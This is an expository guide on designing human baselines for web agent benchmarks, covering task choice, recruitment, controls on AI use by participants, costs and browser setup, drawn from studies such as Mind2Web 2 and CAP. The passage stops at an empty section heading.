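# Human baselines for web agent benchmarks: browser setup, timing, recording and source attribution

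## What a human baseline is and what it has to match

A human baseline is the measured performance of people on a benchmark's tasks, which researchers use as a reference for AI systems attempting the same tasks. Web agents are AI systems that carry out tasks on websites, through a browser or search tools. A web agent benchmark consists of written tasks, the websites where the work happens, and a grader (a person, script or model) that decides whether an attempt succeeded. Researchers usually report results as a success rate, the share of attempts that meet every requirement of the task.

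*Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (Yin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that opens a copy of Gmail and has to mark all five unread invoice emails as read. When the agent stops, a script compares the mailbox with the required end state. The agent fails if it marks only four of the five, or if it also marks an unrelated message, because the task forbids any other changes. The result does not depend on the route the agent took or on its report that it has finished.

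### Live websites and hosted copies

The Gmail in that task is a copy that the researchers host. Other benchmarks use the live web. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sends agents to 144 real platforms for 153 everyday tasks, such as ordering a meal on DoorDash or setting up a meeting poll on Doodle. Its software blocks the last request of each task, so no order reaches the restaurant.

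*WebPageBench* (2026) points out that a live benchmark can cover hundreds of sites, but that the content drifts, many sites try to block bots, and a language model usually does the grading. On a hosted copy, a script can read the application's state directly, but the setting is somewhat less realistic. *WebForge* (2026) cites a check of live tasks sampled from Mind2Web, a 2023 collection spanning 137 websites, which found that 12% had expired within one year. *TimeWarp* (2026) raises the problem that a task can remain valid while its answer changes, which makes the stored answer wrong.

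For a human baseline, the main difference between a hosted copy and the live web is how long the baseline stays valid. Researchers can reset a hosted copy and show the same pages to a person this year and to an agent next year. On the live web, people and agents have to work close together in time, or they may not be doing the same task. In *CAP*, which has 420 tasks on 108 live sites, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) kept the annotation and evaluation of each task within roughly a week of each other. They recommend reporting the evaluation date alongside the scores.

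On live sites, part of the gap between people and agents can reflect anti-bot defences rather than ability. A CAPTCHA, a test meant to tell people from programs, may delay a person by a few seconds but end an agent's attempt. Zhang and colleagues inspected 26 failed runs by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and found that eight had run into anti-bot defences.

### What a baseline is for

Researchers collect human attempts for three purposes, and attempts that serve one purpose may be of little use for another.

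The most basic purpose of a human baseline is to show that the tasks can be done, because some benchmarks contain impossible ones. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a desktop task that asked for the battery percentage on a virtual machine with no battery data. The benchmark had recorded a failure for the agent, but a person would have failed too. One success is enough to prove that a task is possible, and it hardly matters whether the person already knew the site well. A failure is much weaker evidence that a task is impossible. The twelve computer science students who attempted the tasks in *CAP* fully completed only 10% of them, but when Xu and colleagues reviewed the failed attempts, they found that people had typically missed a single requirement in a long chain of steps, each of which they could perform.

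A baseline also shows how agent scores compare with what people can do. The best agent in *CAP* fully completed only 8% of the tasks, but the students managed only 10%. The gap is much wider on WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on hosted sites, where *WebForge* cites 78.24% for people and 14.41% for GPT-4. Such comparisons demand far more of the data than a feasibility check does, since the human score depends on who the people were and what they had to work with. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) says the results depend strongly on the mix of tasks and on the sample of people, who are often just "easy to get", such as graduate students. Xu and colleagues present their human figure as a way to calibrate how hard the tasks are under strict scoring, not as a target for direct comparison.

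The remaining purpose is to compare time or cost. An agent that needs ten times as many steps as a person may not be useful, even if it finishes the task. In *ComponentBench* (2026), which tests agents on individual interface components, one agent built on Gemini 3 Flash passed 95.2% of the tasks but only 56.1% within the number of steps that a person took. Even the fastest setup took 3.7 times as long as the matched human reference. Steps are also an inconsistent unit. A single step by the Gemini agent can include up to four basic actions, so the 56.1% overstates its efficiency.

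### What is not a human baseline

Papers on web agents contain a good deal of other human work, and some of it looks like a baseline at first glance.

A reference answer is the solution an annotator writes down for the grader to check against. One task in *Mind2Web 2* (2025), a benchmark of long web searches, asks for the first commit (saved code change) that added support for the LLaVA model to a well-known software library. The grading script contains the expected commit ID, the date (December 7, 2023) and five contributors' names. A person produced or checked that answer, but it scores 100% by definition, so it doesn't show how often people new to the task would get it right. The human runs in *ClawBench* also serve as references, though this is less obvious. An annotator completed each of the 153 tasks once, under the same recording setup as the agents, and the automatic judge compares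 every agent run with that human run. The human runs have real durations, with a median of 266 seconds, but they yield no success rate because the researchers made sure every task had a finished run.

Demonstrations are recordings of people carrying out tasks, which developers collect so that a model can learn to imitate the actions. A developer who wants good examples has good reason to discard failed attempts, but a baseline needs the information in them. The measurement also differs. In the original Mind2Web, a separate benchmark from *Mind2Web 2*, a model has to predict the next recorded action on a saved page, so its score doesn't measure whether it would have finished the task.

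Human grading of agents causes the most confusion, because the word "human" then appears in the results table. *ClawBench* lists a "Human SR" (success rate) of 34.64% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. This is the share of the agent's runs that a human reviewer passed, not the success rate of people attempting the tasks. The automatic judge passed 33.33%. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026), people also grade agents. They review every run that the automatic grader failed and change the verdict where the evidence shows that the agent completed the task.

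### What has to match

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, give the general rule that people should do the same tasks as the AI system under the same conditions, including the instructions, response format and access to external tools. Web tasks often can't fully meet this rule, because a person cannot read forty pages at once and an agent may not get past a CAPTCHA. Where conditions differ, it makes sense to report any differences between the human test and the AI test, as the reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) recommends for AI evaluations in chemistry and biology.

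Eight conditions matter most, and a mismatch in any one of them can tilt the result.

| Condition | Example of a mismatch | Who gains |
|---|---|---|
| Task version | People search a shop in March; agents search it in September, after the product has gone | People |
| Prior knowledge | A completer helped to write the task and goes straight to the right page | People |
| Tools | The agent runs a script over 200 pages; the person has to open each one | Agents |
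| Browser | A saved login carries the person past a sign-up form that stops the agent | People |
| Clock | People must stop after an hour; the agent may run all night | Agents |
| Demand for sources | The grader fails claims without links, but only the people's instructions ask for links | People |
| Number of tries | Each person gets one attempt; the agent's best of three runs counts | Agents |
| Grader | A strict script scores the agent; a lenient colleague scores the people | People |

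Yin and colleagues measured the effect of one of these conditions, prior knowledge, almost directly. On 140 tasks, each completer (a person who attempts tasks for the baseline) tried a task once with only the instruction, and then again straight after the researchers had reset the website. On the unmodified sites, the success rate rose only from 76.4% to 80.7%, but the median time more than halved, from 75.7 seconds to 32.3. Repeating the same task is an extreme form of prior knowledge, so a completer who merely knows the website would probably gain less. Even so, these results suggest that a baseline from experienced users could be badly misleading about speed even if its success rate is roughly right.

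A mismatch between task versions is easy to overlook because tasks are changed for good reasons. *Surfer 2* (2025), a developer's report on its own agent, describes corrections to 71 WebArena tasks with wrong labels and a new grading method that tolerates harmless differences in wording. The corrections may well be improvements, but the human baseline of 78.24% comes from the original benchmark. An agent's score on the corrected version has no matching baseline until people attempt that version or somebody regrades the original human answers.

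Benchmark scores depend on the grader as well as the agent. Dong and colleagues re-examined 150 agent runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures and judged 15.3% of those verdicts wrong. On WebArena, the answer check had rejected acceptable results in 5 of the 23 runs they examined. On AssistantBench, which uses the open web, 5 of 23 failures came from broken tasks, with causes including dead search engines and CAPTCHAs. The samples are small, and because the audit covered only failures, it does not measure how often graders pass bad work. Still, the findings suggest that agents would gain points unrelated to ability if researchers corrected agents' false failures, as the reviewers of WebArena-Lite do, but left people's failures as the script scored them. Xu and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring people and agents with the same judge and criteria.

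Of all the test conditions, papers seem most likely to omit the time limit. None of these studies counts how often this happens for web benchmarks, but *HumanVQA* (2026) does for a neighbouring field, benchmarks for models that interpret images. Of 101 reports on such benchmarks, 49 include a human baseline, and only one of those 49 states a time constraint. Even when limits are stated, people and agents may have different kinds. In *CAP*, the students had one hour per task, while the open-source agents had a maximum of 50 steps. Neither limit converts neatly into the other, so it is best to report both.

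### The Mind2Web 2 study

*Mind2Web 2* is a useful example because its appendix prints the instructions that the completers received. The benchmark has 130 search tasks that take many steps and often many websites. One asks for the latest winner of the Pritzker Prize (an architecture award), the winner's highest degree, and two past projects with location, year and a link to photos. For the human baseline, the researchers drew 30 tasks at random and gave each to three of seven completers, for 90 planned attempts, or about 13 per person. Like the agents, the completers had to search the web and link every claim to a source. Each agent also had three runs per task, matching the three human attempts. The completers worked in a browser without AI tools, while the agents could use whatever tools they came with, including code interpreters. The agents' published scores cover the full test set of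 120 tasks, and the people saw only a quarter of these. The headline comparison of 54% full success for people with 28% for the best agent is therefore between different sets of tasks.

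## Choosing the people, the tasks and the rules

### Whom the baseline stands for

Before recruiting anyone, researchers have to decide whether the baseline will represent the performance of typical web users, trained students or working professionals. The choice depends on the comparison they want to make. An ordinary shopper is the natural reference for an agent that orders groceries, and an accountant for one that a firm might use to do an accountant's work. Students are easier to recruit than either, and several benchmarks use them for their baselines.

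In *OSWorld* (2024), a benchmark of 369 desktop tasks, computer science students with basic computer skills who were new to both the tasks and the software completed 72.36% of the tasks. Under the same set-up, people completed 88% of 100 tasks sampled from WebArena, for which the usual human figure is 78.24%. The samples differ, and the people and grading may differ too, so it is impossible to tell how much of the ten-point gap comes from the people. An agent that scored 83% on WebArena would beat the usual human figure but fall short of the 88% baseline.

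Aji, Ramadhan and colleagues (2026), in *HyperBrowseComp*, chose participants by much stricter criteria. Their benchmark has 423 very hard search questions in 13 languages. For the human test, they chose native speakers from the top of their undergraduate class who had also scored above 90% on an exam made from question-answering and language-inference datasets. Even this group answered only 15 of 30 questions: six of ten in Indonesian, six of ten in Vietnamese and three of ten in Thai. The Thai speakers came from a computer science school and the others from a business school. Because each language had different participants and each question had only one attempt, it's unclear whether the Thai questions were harder or the Thai speakers were weaker searchers.

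Hiring professionals does not guarantee a reliable baseline, because their accuracy varies a great deal. *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) describes a study of 12 accountants that the company Mercor published in October 2026. All 12 were licensed and had about five and a half years' experience on average, although the study's title calls them "junior". Each worked through four month-end scenarios, searching a company's files for the right numbers and delivering a table of results. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts, while the accountants' accuracy ranged from 0% to about 90% and averaged about 37%. With a spread that wide among the accountants, a baseline from only two or three of them could have been far above or below that average.

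The comparison calls for some caution because Mercor sells expert labour to AI developers and so has a commercial interest in how people and models compare, though it isn't obvious which result would suit it best. It hired 30,000 contractors in 2025, according to Fortune (2026). The tasks were also simplified versions of those in Mercor's own benchmark. On the full version, *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) reports a top model score of only 56.4%. The task writers had originally set out to defeat AI models, so the scenarios were full of traps, and one overlooked number could ruin a whole answer. They had expected scores of about 30% from a junior accountant and 55% from a mid-level one. Barton says the tasks cover only part of an accountant's job and leave out colleagues, clients and knowledge of the company.

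Experts often fail on long tasks in other fields too. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) relies on skilled professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, most from leading universities. They succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts at the short tasks but only 286 of 558 at the longer ones. Researchers who plan a study assuming that experts will nearly always succeed will probably collect too few successful attempts.

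### Which tasks, and how many people on each

Few teams can afford to have people attempt every task, so most will need a subset. A script should draw it at random before anybody has looked at which tasks seem pleasant or quick. If the benchmark has distinct parts, such as shopping and travel, it makes sense to draw from each part in proportion to its size. The team then needs to score the agents on exactly the same subset, since even a random draw can be easier or harder than the full benchmark.

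In the results of Aji and colleagues, the size of the human lead depends on which questions are compared. People answered 50% of the 30 questions they attempted. The best model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, answered 31.68% of the full set, which would put people 18 points ahead. On the same 30 questions, the model answered 13, or 43%, so people led by only two questions. Those 30 questions covered only three of the 13 languages, which may explain part of the difference between the model's two scores.

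The next choice is whether to spend a fixed number of attempts on more tasks or on more people per task. If attempts are independent once the task is fixed, the variance of the average success rate is roughly

T/n + W/(nk),

where n is the number of tasks, k the number of people on each, T the variance in difficulty between tasks, and W the remaining variance between attempts at the same task. Suppose that people succeed 54% of the time overall, as in *Mind2Web 2*, and that the chance of success varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points (an assumption). Thirty tasks with one person each then give a standard error of 9.1 points. Three people per task bring it down to 6.9. But 90 tasks with one person each, which cost the same number of attempts, give 5.3. No number of extra people on the original 30 tasks would get below 5.5.

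A team that only wants the average should spread its people over more tasks. Assigning three people to each task helps show where failures come from. If all three fail, the task may be broken or badly worded, while a single failure looks more like that person's mistake.

A more demanding design has every participant attempt every task. In *Beyond Task Completion* (2026), a study of programs that run in a text terminal, six experienced programmers each attempted all 84 tasks. The resulting 504 first attempts let researchers distinguish hard tasks from weak programmers, which the three-language test could not do. The programmers worked in shuffled order so that they wouldn't do tasks from the same software project in a row and learn its quirks. After the first round, they retried their failed tasks until every one passed. Only the first round can give a success rate, but the later rounds show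 that the tasks are possible.

People's attempts will also reveal faults in the tasks. *OSWorld* reports four rounds of checks that took more than 400 hours, with task repairs continuing during the human and agent experiments. To keep every attempt on the same version of a task, it is best to run a small pilot, freeze the wording and the grader, and then either leave each task unchanged or drop it for both people and agents.

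### Keeping out prior knowledge

*Mind2Web 2* barred each task's creators and reviewers from completing that task in its human study. As worded, the rule would still let someone write one task and complete another. That person wouldn't know the answer, but would know what kind of answer scores well. This may be hard to avoid in a small laboratory where the same dozen people do everything. *Beyond Task Completion* followed a stricter rule, under which none of the six programmers had helped choose the software or build any task.

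Even if task authors are barred from taking part, other people may already know some of the answers. Someone who follows architecture, for example, may know who won the latest Pritzker Prize. Participants in *Mind2Web 2* had to tell the researchers before starting if they had prior knowledge of a task, such as already knowing the answer. Like the agents, they also had to look everything up, even if they remembered it.

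Requiring completers to look things up makes the answer checkable, but a person who remembers the winner's name can still type it straight into the search box and save several minutes. Researchers can detect this only if completers must also declare when they already know the answer. The simplest remedy is then to give the task to somebody else. Completers who know the website need not be replaced, since a typical user may well know Amazon or IKEA, and excluding all such people would make the sample odd. A yes-or-no question about each main site, asked before the attempt, is enough to compare those who know the site with those who don't.

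Aji and colleagues gave 500 candidate questions to seven models without internet access and removed 77 that the models could answer from memory or by a lucky guess, using a stricter rule for answers that are hard to guess. A similar check on people would be quick. Completers could be shown each question and given a minute to answer it without a browser before the attempt starts. That minute must not count toward the time recorded for the attempt.

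### Trial tasks and selection

*Mind2Web 2* screened participants with two simplified trial tasks. The researchers reviewed the answers and gave feedback, and only people who followed the instructions and met the quality standard went on to the main study.

A trial of this kind changes the baseline through both training and selection. Some first attempts fail because the person forgot a link or misunderstood how much detail the answer needed, and feedback removes these failures. This training seems fair to the agents, whose developers have also tuned them to follow instructions and whose prompts spell out the required format. The trial also selects participants, because people who do badly in it never enter the average.

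Screening applicants with a trial can raise the baseline by changing who takes part. Suppose half of the applicants would succeed on 65% of the real tasks and the other half on 35%, for an average of 50%. If 90% of the stronger group and 50% of the weaker group pass the trial, the stronger group makes up 64% of those who remain, and the baseline rises to about 54%. That figure describes people who can pass the trial, and it would be wrong to present it as the performance of people in general.

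The trial is still worth running, because without one the baseline may include people who never understood the task, and their results are poor evidence of ability. But readers need to know how strong the filter was, so researchers should report how many people applied, how many failed the trial and why. An entry exam with a 90% pass mark is a far stronger filter than two practice tasks with feedback. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)*, developers should likewise disclose any features of recruitment likely to bias the sample.

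### Keeping AI out of a human baseline

If a completer asks a chatbot for the answer, the attempt is no longer a human one. *Mind2Web 2* and *HyperBrowseComp* therefore banned completers from using AI tools. Most of the evidence on how well people follow such bans comes from paid online surveys.

The best data on how often people use AI in paid studies come from Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. They matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 people who used it at least weekly with their records on Prolific, where researchers pay participants for online studies. Of these participants, 68% had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, but only 1% of the group's 712,930 submissions involved it. Five percent of the participants produced 64% of the assisted submissions.

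That 1% counts AI use whether or not the study allowed it, which the researchers didn't know in most cases. It also leaves out other chatbots, which most of these people used as well. Where the chats revealed an explicit ban, 60 assisted submissions had reached a payment decision, and all 60 were paid despite the ban. The rate at which people broke such bans can't be calculated without knowing how many saw one and obeyed it.

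Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, tested whether asking survey participants not to use AI reduces its use. In their summer 2025 surveys, suspected AI use was under 10% on Prolific and over 80% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an older platform for small paid jobs. When they asked a separate group of 50 Prolific participants not to use AI, they found no suspected cases. This is encouraging, but zero out of 50 is compatible with a true rate of around 6%, and the survey took only five minutes and asked for opinions about drones. They did not test the request on Mechanical Turk.

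Long web searches are probably a harder case. Sehgal and colleagues found more AI use on longer tasks, and a chatbot can do all of the work on a search question with a definite answer. AI use was also concentrated among a few workers, so in a study that seven people complete, probably either nobody cheats or one person cheats repeatedly and spoils a seventh of the data.

#### Which checks work

*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* identifies five tests that AI agents filling in surveys on their own often fail but people rarely do. Every commercial agent running on a general prompt failed at least one test, compared with only 2.4% of people whose identity the researchers had verified in person. On the online platforms, failure rates ranged from 6.0% on Prolific to 41.0% in the category that includes Mechanical Turk. Some of those failures may come from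 real people who looked up answers or pasted text.

A person using a chatbot in another tab is harder to catch. Xu and Malkin found copying and pasting to be a fairly reliable sign of AI use in their surveys. But *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a Prolific pilot in which 45% of participants copied or pasted on a page with an open question, and it seems unlikely that all of them were using AI. For web tasks, copying and pasting is nearly useless as a sign because people have to paste links into their answers. Blocking the clipboard would make the work very unpleasant, and on Mechanical Turk it lowered the quality of the data.

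Web studies have a better option, since researchers can log the pages that a completer visits. The log shows visits to chatbots and suspicious gaps, such as an answer that cites four pages when the completer opened only one of them. A screen recording can show a long paragraph appearing all at once. Neither method detects chatbot use on a separate phone, so high-stakes studies should bring people into a room or supervise them by video call.

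Asking completers whether they used AI also helps. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) reports that 44 of 100 surveyed researchers who had collected free-text answers online had noticed AI-written ones, and nine of the 44 knew because workers had told them. Completers are more likely to be honest if the answer doesn't cost them their pay. A sensible rule is to pay for every attempt, ask after each one whether they used any AI tool, and replace the attempts where they say yes.

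#### AI summaries on search pages

A ban on chatbots does not clearly cover the AI-written summaries that search engines such as Google now put above many search results. The printed instructions for *Mind2Web 2* forbid "AI tools (e.g., ChatGPT)" but do not mention these summaries, which participants can read without opening any AI tool. Two careful participants could interpret the rule differently, so that one skips the summaries and the other relies on them.

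Requiring a link to a page for every claim limits the damage from summaries, because the person completing the task still has to find a source that supports the claim. But a summary can supply the name or date that makes the source easy to find, and if the task requires combining facts from several pages, the summary may already combine many of them.

Whether to allow AI summaries in search results depends on whom the baseline represents, and leaving the choice to each completer is the worst option. If the baseline represents people working without AI, the researchers should hide the summaries in the browser, test that this works, and tell completers to ignore any that still appear. If it represents typical users, the summaries can stay, because removing a standard part of the search page would make the test less realistic. The result should then be labelled as a baseline for people with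 AI-assisted search.

### Pay and motivation

Web tasks are tedious, and tired or bored people make mistakes that have little to do with ability. In *Mind2Web 2*, the most common human error was breaking a condition stated in the task. One person, asked for datasets from universities in the United States, included one from the University of Waterloo, which is in Canada. Pay seems likely to affect how carefully people check such conditions, but none of the studies discussed here measured its effect on success in web tasks.

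The limited evidence suggests that higher pay alone won't keep people honest. Sehgal and colleagues found that AI use was more common on better-paid submissions, even after adjusting for length. This is a correlation, and better-paid studies may differ in other ways, such as asking harder questions.

The form of payment probably matters as much as the amount. A flat fee per task rewards people for stopping at the first plausible answer, which lowers the success rate and shortens the times. Hourly pay removes that pressure but gives them no reason to hurry. A reasonable compromise is hourly pay with a modest, pre-announced bonus for each fully correct answer and a clear rule on when people may give up. If speed is the main result, participants also need to know that they are being timed.

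*From Benchmark to Bench* (2026) notes that the ethics code of NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, calls for paying participants at least the minimum wage in the data collector's country. The study's own human participants were four practising chemists who took part as part of their normal work, without separate pay. Colleagues like these may be more motivated than strangers, but they may also want the project to succeed, so the report should state how participants were paid, even if they received no separate pay.

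### A worked plan: 30 tasks, three people each

Suppose a team wants a baseline for search tasks about as long as those in *Mind2Web 2*, which took people an average of 18.4 minutes per attempt. The participants will be adults who use the web daily and have passed a trial, and they will work without AI. The team draws 30 tasks at random and plans three attempts at each, or 90 in all.

It invites 12 applicants and assumes that nine will pass. It splits the nine into three groups of three. For each group, a script shuffles the 30 tasks and assigns ten to each member. Three people therefore attempt each task, one from each group, and nobody sees the same task twice. Ten attempts, including set-up, take each person a little under five hours, which is better spread over two or three sessions.

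The costs below assume $25 an hour for completers, $50 an hour for staff, a recruitment fee of 30% of completers' pay, and technical faults that force the team to repeat one attempt in ten. These are round numbers for planning and leave out bonuses and taxes.

| Item | Assumption | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and two trial tasks | 12 applicants, 1 hour each | 12.0 | $300 |
| Attempts | 90 at 18.4 minutes | 27.6 | $690 |
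| Browser reset, export and upload | 90 at 10 minutes | 15.0 | $375 |
| Repeated attempts, with set-up | 9 at 28.4 minutes | 4.3 | $107 |
| Recruitment fee | 30% of $1,472 | – | $441 |
| Staff: preparation and pilot | 16 hours | 16.0 | $800 |
| Staff: feedback on trials | 12 at 30 minutes | 6.0 | $300 |
| Staff: checking and grading | 99 at 15 minutes | 24.8 | $1,238 |
| Total | | about 106 | about $4,250 |

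The attempts take up only about a quarter of the hours, so a team that budgets only for 90 attempts of 18 minutes each will run out of money before it has graded any of them.

Longer tasks and more expensive people raise the cost quickly. The questions in *HyperBrowseComp* took people 89.5 minutes on average, and Dong and colleagues cite a median of about 1.6 hours for the office workflows in OSWorld 2.0. At 89.5 minutes per attempt, the same plan costs about $8,100. With professionals at $100 an hour, it costs about $10,000 for the shorter tasks and about $25,200 for the longer ones, even if grading takes no more time. At that price, a team may prefer one professional per task, with a second attempt only where the first one fails. The success rate should then come from the first attempts alone, since retrying only the failed tasks would raise it.

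## Setting up the browser

### What an ordinary browser carries into a task

A browser in daily use holds saved passwords, years of history, extensions and cookies (small files that let a website recognise a returning visitor). Some of these change the pages the owner sees, while the rest mostly affect how quickly the owner works.

| Carried in | Possible effect on the pages | Possible effect on speed |
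|---|---|---|
| Cookies | A chosen store, currency or half-full basket is still there | No consent banner to dismiss |
| Logins | Member prices, past orders, recommendations | No sign-up form or password |
| History | Results adjusted to earlier visits | The address bar completes a familiar address after two letters |
| Autofill | None | Name, address and card filled in at once |
| Extensions | An ad blocker hides sponsored results; a coupon tool adds offers | A translator saves time; a blocker that breaks a page costs it |
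| Language | Different results, or a different version of the site | Slower for anyone who reads the language poorly |
| Location | Different shops, stock and currency, or no access at all | More searching if the site assumes the wrong city |

Suppose the task is to order groceries for delivery. A person whose browser has a saved login, address and card can check out in a few clicks, while an agent in an empty browser has to open an account, confirm an email address and type everything in. The person would look much faster without being any better at the task. None of the studies discussed here measured how much time stored details save, but there is good evidence on how browser setup affects search results and prices.

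### Personalised search results

The most thorough measurements of search personalisation date from 2012 and 2013 and are reported in *Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues, 2017). The researchers paid 200 Google users and 100 Bing users in the United States to run the same 80 searches while signed in to their own accounts. Each search passed through the researchers' server, which ran it at the same moment from two nearly blank accounts. Those two accounts should have received identical results, so any difference between them was noise. After the researchers subtracted this noise, 11.7% of Google's results and 15.8% of Bing's differed because of personalisation. Results at the top of the page changed less than those at the bottom. Factual searches such as "what is gluten" were among the least affected, and searches for shop chains and political topics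 were among the most.

To find the causes, the researchers created accounts that differed in only one feature and ran 120 searches a day from each for 30 days. Only being signed in and the location of the network address had a measurable effect. The type of browser, the account holder's stated age and gender, and earlier searches, clicks and page visits had no measurable effect. Both effects were modest. On Google, signing in changed the order of the results more than which results appeared. Between US states, the average overlap of two results pages (shared results divided by all distinct results on either page) was 0.91. Two pages of ten results with nine in common would score 0.82, so on average less than one result in ten changed.

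Signing in can also undo an attempt to keep everyone's location the same. All the participants' searches reached Google from one network address, but many people still got results for shops in other places. A team that routes everyone through one address therefore also needs to keep them signed out.

Location affects results much more when the search is for something nearby. Kliman-Silver, Hannak and colleagues (2015), in *Location, Location, Location*, sent 240 searches to the mobile version of Google with GPS coordinates from across the United States. For terms such as "bank" or "hospital", between 18% and 34% of the results depended on the location, and the share grew with the distance between locations. Results for politicians' names and controversial issues barely changed. The local searches were also very noisy. Two identical browsers that ran the same search from the same place at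 the same time often got substantially different results, so a person and an agent may see different lists of cafés even if their setups are the same.

The finding that history has no effect may no longer hold. In *Digital Gatekeeping*, Damião, Reis and colleagues (2025) ran automated browsers in Israel, Saudi Arabia, Brazil and New York on three search engines. One group of browsers differed only in location, a second also used the local language, and a third added a history of 20 visited news pages, with their cookies. Results diverged more with each addition, but the extra effect of history was statistically significant only on Google, even though the browsers had no Google accounts. The study focused on searches about the Israel-Palestine conflict, where results varied more than for searches such as "how to tie a tie". These results are a good reason to start people with an empty history,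 but they don't show that history would change the answer to a typical benchmark task.

Studies also disagree on whether the browser affects search results. Hannák and colleagues found no effect, whereas *Evaluating Web Search Engines Results for Personalization and User Tracking* (2022) reports that different browsers displayed different results. Giving everyone the same browser takes little effort, so there is no need to settle the question first.

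A search made a few minutes earlier can affect results more than any of this. When Hannák and colleagues searched from Boston for "hawaii" and then for the clothing chain Urban Outfitters, Google included results for the chain in Hawaii. In another experiment, searching for "test" changed about three of the ten results for "touring" if the second search followed within ten minutes, but had no effect after that. This carry-over occurred on Google with or without an account, but not on Bing or DuckDuckGo. It is part of normal searching within a task and should stay, but a completer's last search for one task can also affect the first search for the next.

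### Prices that differ at random

In September 2025, volunteers in five tests put the same 18 to 20 groceries from the same store into their baskets on Instacart, a delivery platform, at the same time. According to Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025), 74% of the items had more than one price. The highest price for those items averaged 13% above the lowest, and the totals for identical baskets varied by about 7%. Age, race, gender and income did not explain the differences, and neither did earlier use of Instacart in the tests that recorded it.

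The Associated Press reported in *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025) that Instacart ended the programme that December and said it had assigned the prices at random. If so, a clean browser would not have prevented the price differences. One Washington store offered the same dozen eggs at $3.99, $4.28, $4.59, $4.69 and $4.79. On a task that asks for a dozen eggs under $4.50, a person or an agent could fail because the site showed them one of the three higher prices. For shopping tasks, it is therefore best to save a screenshot of the price and grade the answer against that rather than a price a researcher saw earlier.

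In the study's online sessions, participants had to do the setup themselves. Only 193 of 437 submissions were usable, even though the sessions lasted an hour and staff guided people by video call. Some volunteers chose the wrong store or package size, and others sent screenshots with items missing. Researchers will lose fewer attempts if they give people a browser that is ready to use.

### Four ways to prepare a browser

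| Setup | What it removes | Main drawback | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday profile | Nothing | Differs from person to person; private data may appear in recordings | Measuring people as they normally work |
| Private window | Cookies and logins from the normal window | Extensions are off by default; the session's history and cookies go when it closes | Checking that a page is public |
| New profile | History, cookies, logins, autofill and extensions | Shares the computer, screen and network with everything else | Most human baselines |
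| Fresh virtual machine or container | The above, plus differences in software and settings | More technical work; sites may block addresses in data centres | Giving people and agents the same machine |

An everyday browser profile can be the right choice if the agent will also have the user's saved logins and address. For example, a company that sells such an agent may want to know whether it outperforms customers using their own computers. For that comparison, the agent needs an account with similar saved details.

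People using private windows can still get different search results. TechRadar's *Google search results are personalized even when incognito, study finds* describes a test in which 87 people searched Google for the same three political terms. Their results differed markedly, even when they were logged out and using private windows. DuckDuckGo, which competes with Google, ran the test and attributed the differences to personalisation. But the differences don't show that Google recognised anyone, since a private window leaves the network address unchanged and even identical browsers can get different results. A new profile or virtual machine has the same limits, so researchers must control for location separately.

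For a small study, a new browser profile is usually enough. It takes a few minutes to create, and completers can keep using a computer they know. A virtual machine (a simulated computer that runs inside a real one) or a container (a lighter package that isolates a program and its settings) makes more sense when the benchmark already runs in one, or when researchers need to restore the same starting state hundreds of times. If completers have to use it remotely, researchers should check in a pilot that any delay doesn't slow completers down.

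### The browser rule in Mind2Web 2

*Mind2Web 2* told its completers to use a clean Chrome window, without signing in or using incognito mode. The instructions don't explain the ban on incognito, but it was probably because the study used a Chrome extension to log time and pages, and Chrome turns all extensions off by default in incognito windows (Android Authority, *Developers can now stop their Chrome extensions from working in Incognito mode*, 2015). A completer who used incognito without changing that setting could finish a long task with an empty log.

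Chrome blocks extensions in incognito windows by default because private windows are supposed to leave no record. Perry (2010) explained in *Enabling extensions in incognito*, a message to Chrome extension developers, that nothing stops an extension from writing private browsing data to disk. Google's developers debated the problem at length before leaving the decision to users, who can allow each extension separately (Chromium Blog, 2010). An extension's developer can also prevent it from running in incognito.

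Even with the extension allowed, the log could be unreliable. According to Google's *Manifest* documentation, normal and incognito windows share the standard storage for extensions. If the timing extension keeps its records there, a completer who checks personal email in a normal window during the task could add those minutes to the export. A normal profile also keeps its history after the window closes, so researchers can consult it if the log fails. Elsewhere in the study, the people who checked the tasks opened pages in incognito windows to confirm that no login was necessary.

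The rule still has gaps. All normal windows of one Chrome profile share cookies, logins and history, so somebody who closes the old tabs and opens a new window could wrongly believe that the profile is clean. "Without signing in" is also ambiguous, since it could refer to Chrome, to Google or to every website.

The instructions then allow "personal browser extensions and setups", which undoes part of the cleaning. One person may have an ad blocker and a translator while another has neither. Some extensions use a language model to summarise pages or answer questions. The separate ban on AI tools covers these in principle, but someone who has had one installed for a long time may not think of it as an AI tool.

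Completers who wrote their answers in Google Docs were probably signed in to Google Search as well. They had to open a new document for each answer, which normally requires a Google account, and one login covers all of Google's services. Keeping the document in a separate browser profile would avoid this, but an extension in the research profile would not record work done there, so the log would omit the time spent writing. It would be simpler for staff to create each document in advance and share a link that lets people edit without an account, or to use a plain text page instead.

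The instructions also don't require completers to clear the browser between tasks. Completers had to delete the timing extension's data before each task, but cookies and history could build up over about 13 attempts. The instructions don't set a language or location either.

These gaps probably had little effect on the 54% success rate. The benchmark excludes tasks that need a login, and many of its questions are factual, the kind for which search engines personalise results least. The gaps are more likely to have affected completion times, because extensions and saved settings can shorten a task by minutes without changing the answer. They would matter more in a study of bookings or purchases that used the same rule.

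### When sites block the agent

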